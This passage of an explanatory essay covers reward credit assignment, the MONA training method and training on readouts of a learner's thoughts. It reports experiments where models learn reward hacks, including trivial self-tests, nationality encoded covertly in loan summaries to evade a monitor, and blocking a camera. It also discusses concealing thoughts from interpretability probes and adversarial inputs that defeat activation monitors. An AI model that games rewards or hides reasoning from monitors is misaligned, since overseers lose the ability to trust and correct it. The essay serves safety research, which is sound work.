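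λ matters least in the long run because, if each thought has its own value, practice brings the value of helping to the same level whatever λ is. The discount factor and the episode boundary do change where the values settle. The table shows this for the thoughts of helping, the smile and the button when a reward of 1 comes as the button thought ends.

| Setting | Helping | Smile | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
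| γ = 1, one long episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.5, one long episode | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| γ = 1, an episode ends after helping | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the reach is shortened, helping loses value before the button does, because helping is further from the reward. A long reach lets helping keep its value, but also preserves the value of the smile, the button and anything else the robot did to bring about the reward. Suppose the robot once loosened a rug, the old man stumbled, and the robot caught him and got its reward. With γ at 0.9 and one step between loosening the rug and catching him, loosening the rug settles at a value of 0.9.

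The programmers can avoid both problems if they keep the reach short and the operator moves the reward to the deed itself. If γ is 0 and the operator gives a reward of 1 as helping ends, the value of helping settles at 1, and the smile and the button gain no value. Loosening the rug gains value only if the operator rewards it. But the robot no longer learns from consequences, so the operator has to judge each step by how well he expects it to turn out.

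### An overseer's foresight

In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed training AI systems in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i. MONA looks for actions that maximise

rᵢ + aᵢ

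where aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a team that spends weeks on the question, but must not use what actually happens afterwards. In terms of the prediction error, the overseer supplies V(next), and the learner's own estimate of V(next) drops out.

Knox and Stone had also made TAMER ignore future approval, because they trusted trainers to think ahead. Farquhar and colleagues want the short reach for safety, because they worry about reward hacking, in which a program gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The rug example is a multi-step hack, since loosening the rug brings no reward by itself and catching a falling man is good. MONA removes the incentive for such plans even if the overseer never works out why the rug was loosened. It does nothing about single-step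 hacks, such as a flattering reply.

They also describe a compromise that counts the rewards of the next M steps and ignores everything later. Discounting, by contrast, never reduces a reward's weight quite to zero. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps 12 per cent of its value, so a reward of 100 at that distance outweighs an immediate reward of 10. A ten-step horizon would exclude the later reward, however large.

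### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited earlier steps for later rewards.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

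After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing trivial tests for its own code. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the tests the model wrote for itself, but higher on good tests that the researchers withheld.

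Invented scores can illustrate how the reach of credit produces this. Test-writing counts a tenth as much as the code, as in the experiment. In ordinary training, γ is 1.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit to test-writing, ordinary training | Credit to test-writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

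MONA leads to thorough tests here only because they score 0.01 more. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Daniel Filan (2025) objected that a scorer who checked only correctness would give thorough and trivial tests alike full marks, and that trivial tests are the easiest to write. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also favoured thorough tests a little, without being instructed to. The team had not tried a scorer without this bias. So the experiment shows that ordinary training pushes the model towards trivial tests and that MONA removes this push, but not that MONA would produce thorough tests if the overseer scored both kinds equally.

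In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitoring model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

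MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training scored well above it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinarily trained model had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably if the applicant was Welsh than if she was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality secretly. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

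In the third task, a simple program rather than a language model pushes boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the program can push in two if it first blocks the camera with a box. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the program pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the program learned to do it only at longer horizons.

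The researchers also ran this task with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released results that the network with ordinary training exploited the blocked camera 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA with a network that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. This suggests that MONA can remove the exploit as well as keep a program from discovering it.

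The researchers chose these small tasks because the hacks are easy to see. They also tried a task in which two programs bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the programs never settled into it, so the task could not show whether MONA prevents it.

### An overseer who knows too much

How well MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. This approval seems sensible because a good summary should lead to a good decision, but it let credit from the outcome reach the summary through the overseer. The model soon learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to use nationality.

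The same could happen if the operator waited to see how things turned out before approving what the robot did with the rug. Approving based on a prediction is safer, but Filan points out that an overseer might still approve of loosening the rug if they correctly predict a good result but not how the robot will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve, and neither will one who understands the whole scheme. Lindner thinks individual people can seldom predict the result without knowing the method, but agrees that a prediction market could. Its traders might bet on a good result without the overseer learning why they expected one.

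In practice, the overseer would often be another program trained to judge what to approve. Heath trained simple classifiers to estimate how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of the hack, and used the difference as approval. In his best run the network never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. As Heath says, a network that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. He also stopped that run after 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, ran most settings only once, and did not repeat the original training at full length.

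### What a short reach costs

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval matches the value a perfect player would put on the resulting situation, the learner learns the best possible behaviour. If it matches the value of continuing as an imperfect expert would, the learner does at least as well as the expert. An overseer can also recognise a good idea that they would not have had. Lindner finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write, and expects that MONA could produce a better researcher than himself.

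A learner trained this way has trouble finding good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, isn't sure this is a good example. Lee thought about the move for a long time and didn't dismiss it, and the commentators seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan thinks some of the openings programs have discovered are harder to understand, because people see the point only about ten moves later. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but they didn't know of anyone who had tried it.

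In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring would catch most hacks. Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), acknowledges that myopic training lowers performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

The length of a step is part of the same choice. If a step is an entire afternoon of caring for the old man, the robot can loosen the rug and catch him within one step, and MONA offers no protection. If it is a tenth of a second, the operator can't tell what any step is for. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that the overseer can judge accurately. A longer horizon usually improves performance and increases hacking, but in a small example they construct, looking one step ahead earns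 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step looks good but leads to a disaster just beyond the horizon.

### Liking the work or liking the approval

Suppose the operator approves just as the robot steadies the old man, and no later reward reaches back to that step. If the robot is also thinking "the operator approves of this", that thought gains value along with helping. The programmers can keep credit away from earlier or later thoughts by changing λ, γ or the length of an episode, but none of these settings can separate two concepts active in the same step.

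Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, though it does have one to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The proof concerns what training rewards, and an agent's goals needn't match its reward, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in a blog post also called *MONA*. They say an agent might think about its own situation and take a single step that commits its future selves to its goals. They don't expect this, but they can't rule it out.

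The worry is greater for brain-like AGI, because credit that reaches back only a short time can still lead to long-term plans. Byrnes came to like prinsesstårta when he tasted it, and two years later he dropped hints to get another slice. A robot that learned to like approval one step at a time could likewise spend weeks arranging to get more. Training would never have rewarded such a plan, but the robot judges a plan by the value of the concepts in it, and it would value approval highly.

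Byrnes describes a general version of this dilemma in *Reward Function Design*. If learning fits an AGI's desires too closely to its reward, the AGI exploits every mistake in the reward. If programmers limit the learning, the AGI's behaviour in new situations depends on how its existing desires happen to generalize. He thinks switching the learning off after a set time is too crude, and that more selective limits could help but would bring problems of their own. MONA is a selective limit that stops outcomes from teaching the robot to like loosening rugs, but also from teaching it that a plan it likes is bad, unless the overseer foresees this.

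### Credit along a chain of reasoning

Language models that reason before they answer have a similar problem. A model may write hundreds of steps and get one reward for the final answer. The method that DeepSeek used for R1, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer each question several times and compares the results. In its simplest form, the credit for answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

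where Rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in the answer, a token being a word or part of a word, gets the same credit Aᵢ.

Suppose the question is how many whole eggs remain in three boxes of twelve after five have broken. The model answers four times and is right twice, so the mean and standard deviation of its rewards are both 0.5. Each token gets a credit of +1 in a right answer and −1 in a wrong one. One right answer contains a useless remark about protein between its two calculations. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this credit with two finer-grained methods.

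| Step | Chance of a right answer after the step | Outcome reward | Process reward | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36" | 0.9 | +1 | 1 | +0.4 |
| "Eggs contain protein" | 0.9 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| "36 − 5 = 31" | 1.0 | +1 | 1 | +0.1 |

With only an outcome reward, each token of the remark gets as much credit as each token of the multiplication. This error tends to average out over many answers. Answers with the remark are right as often as answers without it, so on average the model gets no more credit for including it than for leaving it out. Until enough answers have accumulated, though, some useless habits grow by chance.

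A process reward comes from a person or a model that scores each step. The last column shows step-level value estimates, which *VinePPO* makes from trial runs. The credit for a step is

V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the chance of a right answer. These estimates are costly and noisy. With ten trial runs from each point and a true chance of 0.9, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.13, so the remark about protein will often seem to have helped or done harm.

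Rewarding each step doesn't necessarily limit how far back credit reaches. When a reader asked whether MONA simply meant using process rewards and no outcome rewards, Farquhar and colleagues replied that a program can reward each step and still carry later rewards back. With γ at 1 and a reward of 1 for the right answer, the protein remark gets 0 for itself, 1 for the subtraction and 1 for the answer, for a total of 2. The coding and loan experiments directly compared step rewards with and without later rewards carried back. Both models got a reward for their first step, but only the model whose first step was also credited with the later reward learned the multi-step hack.

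Step-level value estimates would bring the hack back too. If trivial tests raise the chance of passing from 0.6 to 1, writing them earns a credit of 0.4. These estimates are good for finding which steps lead to reward, but in the coding task the designers don't want the model to learn that. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval derived from results.

### Tokens are not concepts

Credit for a token makes the model more or less likely to write that token in similar circumstances, but in Byrnes's account, credit for a concept changes how attractive every plan containing that concept is. Group relative training doesn't even learn a value for each situation, since it uses the group's average reward instead.

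The comparison with the robot supports the point that when one reward covers a long sequence, whatever accompanies the useful part shares the credit. Assigning credit more finely or using more varied examples can reduce that share. But the comparison doesn't support conclusions about what a language model values. The tokens in "3 × 12 = 36" get the same credit whether the model writes them to work out the answer or because it expects a grader to like them.

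The loan task shows that the text can give little sign of what drives a decision. The monitor read the full summaries and gave penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, even though the applicant's nationality determined who got the loan.

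## Triggering reward from a reading of the learner's current thought

Measuring which concepts were active inside the model might have revealed what the monitor in the loan experiment missed. Such a measurement is a readout when a program or person uses it to decide when to give reward.

With a good readout, the household robot's designer would no longer have to guess when to give the reward. The program could give it as soon as the concept "the person is being helped" becomes active, before the old man smiles or anyone reaches for a button. The designer could even skip the reward and assign a high value to the concept directly.

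### Writing the value in by hand

Byrnes set out this last idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023). He calls it the least bad plan he knows if somebody published a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow, and he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. His example of an intended concept is "human flourishing". The programmers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They train the AGI until it understands the world and human language well enough to have the concept.
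2. They let it watch YouTube videos and record which of its neurons are active when a character says the words "human flourishing".
3. They check by other means that these neurons stand for the right concept.
4. They give the concept a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

From then on, the AGI would judge plans by how strongly they activate the concept, much as the person who admired the moon came to like anything to do with it.

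No reward arrives in this plan, so traces and delays don't matter, but timing still matters on a longer scale. The programmers have to act after the AGI understands human flourishing but before it is willing and able to undermine them, for instance by hiding its thoughts or copying itself. Byrnes hopes there will be such a gap. Isolating the AGI might help, and so might an early stage of training in which it only watches and predicts.

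An AGI that values only human flourishing might forget to recharge its battery. An all-knowing planner would work out that charging serves the goal, but a real one probably needs to place some value on useful habits too. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while ordinary learning passes value from human flourishing to whatever promotes it. He admits that the AGI might then decide it prefers the habits to human flourishing, though he expects a means to end up with less value than its end. The earlier arithmetic for means and ends only partly supports this expectation.

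Byrnes thinks the AGI wouldn't simply make itself believe that people are flourishing, for the same reason that someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it. That person would judge the plan by their present values and reject it. A reader objected that people deceive themselves like this all the time, citing bodybuilders who inject oil to make their arms look muscular. Byrnes replied that some people may just want enormous arms.

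### Did the programmers find the right concept?

The neurons that fire might represent only a person saying the words, so Byrnes would study when they are active and what they connect to before changing any values. The table shows how a few well-chosen observations could distinguish between three candidates.

| What the AGI observes | "Human flourishing" | "Someone says the words" | "A cheerful video" |
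|---|---|---|---|
| Video: a wedding guest toasts "human flourishing" | Active | Active | Active |
| Video: a bored lecturer defines "human flourishing" | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Video: a silent film of a happy picnic | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Real life: old friends laugh over lunch | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Tests like these rule out only the alternatives that someone thought of. Neurons for "people enjoying themselves" might pass all four tests, and the programmers would find the mistake only if they also tried an example such as a nurse at the end of a hard but worthwhile shift. Byrnes thinks it is particularly important for the AGI to regard the real world, but not the videos, as real. That might take some training in a robot body, which would make the plan slower and more expensive.

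"I am being helpful" is a difficult target because the programmers would have to catch the AGI while it was sincerely being helpful, which its behaviour alone can't show. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. They can find "human flourishing" while the AGI watches other people, and likewise "the person is being helped", which the household robot could learn from films of nurses. But a concept that is easy to find isn't necessarily a good one to value. A robot that valued "the person is being helped" might be glad whenever somebody needed help.

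A more ambitious target is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes rejects it because he couldn't recognise an example. He says the things most similar to it in his own mind are philosophical blog posts.

Even if the AGI starts with the right concept, the associations that make up "human flourishing" may conflict as it learns more, and it will have to decide which of them it cares about. For example, it might prevent people from turning themselves into something more than human, because that is a poor match for "human". The plan gives the programmers no control over this, and Byrnes says they can only hope for the best. Elsewhere he says that a person who wonders whether a strange new situation is good can consult their own feelings about it, whereas this AGI would have only the concept. One reader thought this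 underrated existing language models, which already extend human moral judgements to new cases quite well. That is encouraging for the first few surprises, but it is weak evidence about what an AGI would do after rebuilding its whole picture of the world.

### A predictor that scores every thought

Byrnes has also sketched a version that does use reward. He calls it lousy but thinks its chance of working is above zero. People watch the videos too and mark, second by second, when they see good examples of human flourishing or hear the words. The marks train an extra thought assessor, which learns to predict them from the AGI's active concepts. Afterwards, the AGI gets a reward for each thought in proportion to the assessor's score:

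r = c · s, where s = Σ uᵢ·xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of concept i, uᵢ is the weight that the assessor has learned for it, and c is a constant.

Suppose the robot's designers train such an assessor on films of people getting help. In the best case, it gives "the person is being helped" a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. With c at 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and no lasting traces, helping gains 0.5 the first time, while the smile and the button gain nothing. Anything else active at the same time as helping also gains value. But people who get help in films tend to smile. If the assessor gives smiling a weight of 0.4, every smile brings a reward of 0.4, whether or not anyone was helped.

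This kind of reward can also respond to a plan before the robot carries it out. MONA dealt with the loosened rug by relying on an overseer who wouldn't approve of loosening it. A readout of "the person is getting hurt" could trigger a negative reward as soon as the robot thinks of making the old man stumble. A reward that depends only on events in the house can't do this, because nothing has happened yet.

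Byrnes agreed with a reader who said that once an AGI's thoughts had gone far beyond the videos, nobody could tell whether the assessor's scores still meant what they used to.

### Rewards that people may get from thoughts

Byrnes takes these ideas seriously despite their problems because he believes evolution has already used something similar. He proposes two innate drives. Sympathy Reward, the subject of *Social drives 1*, is positive when a person thinks a friend is feeling good and negative when they think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2*, works the same way when the friend's feelings are about that person, so it feels good to be liked and bad to be blamed.

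The genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent a friend's feelings, so an innate circuit needs an indirect way to respond to them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes illustrates his proposal with a spider. A fixed circuit can detect a big spider in view and issue a negative reward, but it can't detect the knowledge that a spider is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider brought a negative reward, people would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor sits between the thoughts and the reward. It learns while the spider is visible, but it also responds to similar thoughts when the spider is out of sight, and its response triggers a real negative reward.

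He thinks sympathy starts from fixed detectors for human faces, voices and touch. These train a predictor to recognise from the active concepts when a person is present. When nobody is present, the predictor keeps responding but its learning rate drops to zero, so it never learns to stop responding to thoughts of absent people. A thought about a distant friend can therefore trigger it.

Byrnes illustrates the result with an all-powerful being who offers him a deal. If he presses a button, a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away for him to observe, will be vaporised, and his spouse will get a small bubble tea. Nobody will ever know. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens would feel bad. An AGI that gets a negative reward only when somebody catches it has no comparable deterrent.

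This is conjecture. Byrnes presented the circuit as a sketch in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. People's reluctance to hurt distant strangers could also have other explanations, such as upbringing. One of his readers could imagine the brain reading its own activity for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that it does so for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

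### Giving an AGI the same drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers built these rewards into an AGI. They would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. Sympathy Reward alone might still produce an AGI that straps everybody to tables and puts them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counteract this, because in people it leads to pride and respect for other people's wishes.

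The programmers would need labels for the AGI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes considers three ways to get them: giving the AGI emotions like a person's so that it learns the concepts from its own experience, letting it watch people and then searching its world-model for the concepts it has formed, or building the concepts by hand. He leans towards the second, which is the YouTube plan applied to emotions instead of flourishing.

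Approval Reward raises a familiar timing problem. Suppose the AGI wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how honest the AGI seems, so Byrnes expects the AGI to learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty. He would rather start from something an AGI could enjoy for its own sake, such as clearing up its confusion, and hope that this grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks something like this happened to him. He isn't sure of the mechanism, and he has an imaginary pessimist compare the plan to a Rube Goldberg machine.

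Every version of the readout also faces the dilemma over limiting an AGI's learning, which Byrnes restates in these notes as the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose an AGI learns which thoughts should feel good from labels, such as those people give to videos.

- If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer mean what the programmers intended, and the AGI will learn from them anyway.
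- If it stops learning from labels, its understanding of the world will go on changing, until what it learned earlier no longer means what it did.

If the robot's designer keeps correcting the readout whenever he disagrees with it, it will learn to predict his opinion, including his mistakes. If he freezes it, the neurons that represented helping last year may now represent something slightly different. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but tentatively prefers to let the readout keep learning, since people already live that way.

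### Rewarding a pattern in a living brain

Experimenters have directly rewarded patterns of brain activity, though these patterns were much simpler than a thought about helping. In one experiment by Coulter, rats thought of a distant spot in the maze more often when doing so earned them food.

Vivek Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, recorded a small group of neurons in the motor cortex of mice. Whenever the neurons' joint activity matched a target pattern, a computer stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons with light. The mice produced the target pattern more and more often. The recorded neurons also became more coordinated, and the way they varied together gradually came to resemble the target. So reward can reshape neural activity as well as make an existing pattern more common.

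In people, researchers use decoded neurofeedback. A brain scanner measures activity at many points in a region, and a program called a decoder estimates what that activity represents. Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues introduced the method in 2011. They first trained a decoder on activity recorded from the visual cortex of ten people looking at striped patches tilted in one of three directions. For five or ten days, the participants then tried to make a green disc on a screen as large as possible by "somehow" changing their brain activity. A larger disc earned them more money. Nobody told them that the disc grew when the activity resembled the pattern for one of the three tilts.

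The participants learned to do this without seeing any stripes. Afterwards they were better at recognising the rewarded tilt in a noisy picture, but not the other two tilts. When the researchers asked them to guess which tilt had been rewarded, they did no better than chance. This is a problem for a designer who hopes that the conscious thought will gain value, because the participants were consciously trying all sorts of things unrelated to stripes.

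Later experiments came closer to changing value. In 2016 Shibata and colleagues showed people faces that they neither liked nor disliked, and rewarded activity in the cingulate cortex that resembled the pattern for a liked face. The 12 people in this group came to like the faces more, while another 12, rewarded for the opposite pattern, came to like them less. The same year, Ai Koizumi and colleagues paired electric shocks with stripes of two colours until 17 people feared the stripes, then rewarded the visual pattern for one of the colours. Their skin's response to that colour, a physical sign of fear, became weaker than their response to the other. This is probably the best human evidence for the designer's plan, because the thing that the rewarded pattern represented gained value, although the participants didn't know what it was.

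In 2016, Aurelio Cortese and colleagues rewarded patterns of brain activity linked to confidence, and changed how sure people felt about their judgements without making the judgements more accurate. This shows that the method is precise, but it also suggests a risk for the robot. Rewarding the activity that normally accompanies "the person is being helped" might make the robot more inclined to believe that it is helping.

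The clinical results are mixed. In 2018 Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues tried the method on 17 people who feared animals such as snakes and spiders. Their skin responses fell, and so did activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, but they didn't report being less afraid. In a double-blind trial published in 2024, Cody Cushing and colleagues treated people with at least two animal phobias and targeted only one of them. Among the 18 people they could analyse, the amygdala's response fell for the targeted animal but not for the other. The group was small for a trial with three different lengths of treatment, and a weaker amygdala response doesn't necessarily mean that people can approach or handle the animal they fear.

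Many people never learn to control the feedback, and timing may be one reason. This kind of scanner measures blood flow, which peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire, and the responses to brief events overlap. In a study by Ethan Oblak and colleagues (2017), volunteers pressed buttons to control a simulated brain signal. They learned faster when the feedback was continuous, despite the lag, but a computer model that learned automatically from reward did better when the feedback came only at intervals. The volunteers could presumably work out that the signal lagged behind their actions, while the model reinforced whatever it was doing when the feedback changed.

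An AGI's programmers could read its activity at every step and give the reward before the next thought began. They wouldn't have the delay of a brain scan that relies on changes in blood flow.

### Can a learner hide from the readout?

Many safety researchers think nobody should train an AI on a reading of its thoughts. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If a program gets a negative reward whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, it may become less deceptive, or it may come to deceive in ways the detector can't find, so that the programmers can no longer rely on the detector to warn them.

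Byrnes agrees about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he argues that a brain-like AGI would be less exposed, because it learns what is true and what is good in different ways. Let w stand for the connections in the world-model and θ for all the connections in a language model:

Brain-like AGI: w changes to reduce errors in predicting the world, and Δvᵢ = α·δ·xᵢ

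Language model: θ changes to increase reward

In the language model, training that responds to the detector can alter the concepts the detector reads, whereas in the brain-like AGI, reward changes only the values v. The world-model still has to predict what will happen, so reward doesn't directly push it to disguise anything.

A week later Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the world-model already contains two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. If the AGI happens to try the undetected plan and it works, reward will select that plan and the AGI will use it more often. A plan that partly escapes the detector may also get slightly more reward than one that is fully detected, so the AGI could reach full concealment in small steps.

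Experiments on monkeys suggest that existing structure holds a learner back, at least for a while. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex. The monkeys learned the task within hours when it required combinations of activity that the neurons already produced, but mostly failed when it required new ones. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys could learn new combinations if they practised for several days. Together with the reshaped activity in Athalye's mice, this suggests that the separation between learning and reward may be less complete in real brains than in Byrnes's diagram.

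Another reader suggested that the human readout is robust because everybody needs an accurate model of other people's feelings. Byrnes answered that a person can have an accurate model that the readout doesn't detect. He believes that some autistic adults find innate reactions to other people, such as the jolt from eye contact, so overwhelming that from early childhood they learn to steer their attention away from whatever triggers them. They still know when somebody is angry with them. This is his own speculation, but if it is right, a learner can know a fact and avoid thinking of it in the form that triggers the reward. The robot could do the same with the rug. If thinking of an act as "making him stumble" brings a negative reward, the robot might come to think of the same act as "seeing whether the rug is loose".

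### What researchers can read in current models

The tools for language models improved a lot in 2025. One of the simplest is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity much like the assessor's score s. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tested one on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced steps of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a representation of "Texas" before answering "Austin". They said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

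Probes do less well against inputs designed to evade them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model misbehave without setting off its monitors. The share of harmful cases a monitor caught fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the attacks still succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

Early in 2026 the company Goodfire used probes as a source of reward to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. It reported that the trained model was 58 per cent less likely to make them. The probes read a fixed copy of the model, so training does not alter the activity they measure, though the model could still learn to write text that produces misleading readings from the fixed copy. When the result came out, people were already arguing about whether anybody should study such methods. According to *It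 Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, opponents fear that the leading companies would adopt the methods and break their own tools for auditing models. The essay argues that this is less likely than opponents think, partly because the companies would have to rebuild highly optimised training systems.

Researchers can find representations of concepts like "deception" or "Texas" in a language model, but they are still some way from finding a representation of "the person is being helped" in a robot and showing that it doesn't actually represent "the person looks helped".

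### Thinking about helping instead of helping

Even if the readout is accurate and the robot never tries to hide anything, the robot can earn rewards by thinking the rewarded thought at the wrong time.

People have some indirect control of this kind. Byrnes can't cry at will, but he can bring on a few tears by picturing kittens shivering in cold rain. He thinks that someone who hates a thing but wants to like it could perhaps come to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments. An AGI might find this easier, since it may be able to change the settings of its own assessors directly.

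Approval Reward tempts people every day to imagine approval that nobody has given. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes supposes that a typical person imagines how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, because each time brings a small reward, a faint version of the pleasure of real approval. He identifies this with pride, and thinks it does a great deal of good because it makes people behave decently when they are alone.

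The robot could picture itself steadying the old man. When it reminisced about his wife on the stairs, the pleasure faded because no reward followed, but here the readout triggers reward every time the robot imagines helping. Suppose the reward each second equals the activity of the concept "the person is being helped". The old man needs help for ten seconds every ten minutes. Real help activates the concept fully, while imagined help activates it at only 0.3.

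| What the robot does for ten minutes | Total reward | Largest reward in any second |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, then helps for ten seconds | 10 | 1 |
| Sits and imagines helping | 180 | 0.3 |

If value is the sum of future rewards, the robot will prefer imagining help to giving it unless imagined help scores below about 0.017. If value is closer to the next reward, as Byrnes believes it is in people, the robot will still prefer real help and will daydream only when it has nothing better to do.

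The hand-written value is safer in this respect. Daydreaming would still be pleasant, but it would produce no reward that could teach the robot to daydream more. A plan to daydream while the old man falls would also include the thought of him falling.

A designer who wants to keep the reward could give it only when a camera also shows somebody getting help. This would stop the daydreams, and it would be stricter than using the camera alone because the robot would also have to believe that it was helping. But the camera's mistakes would affect the reward again, and so would the robot's. If the robot could convince itself that flattery is a kind of help, flattering an old man until he smiled might satisfy both tests. The designer could instead train the readout to tell real help from imagined help, but this requires the robot to represent the difference clearly and also gives it an incentive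 to blur it.

Language models already have a little of the necessary control. In an experiment based on neurofeedback, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each labeled with how strongly it had activated some internal pattern. The models could then shift some of these patterns in the requested direction, and did better with those that had a clear meaning. In another 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models wrote the sentence as instructed, and the word's internal pattern was stronger than when he told them not to think about it. The same thing happened when he said only that they would be rewarded for thinking about the word.
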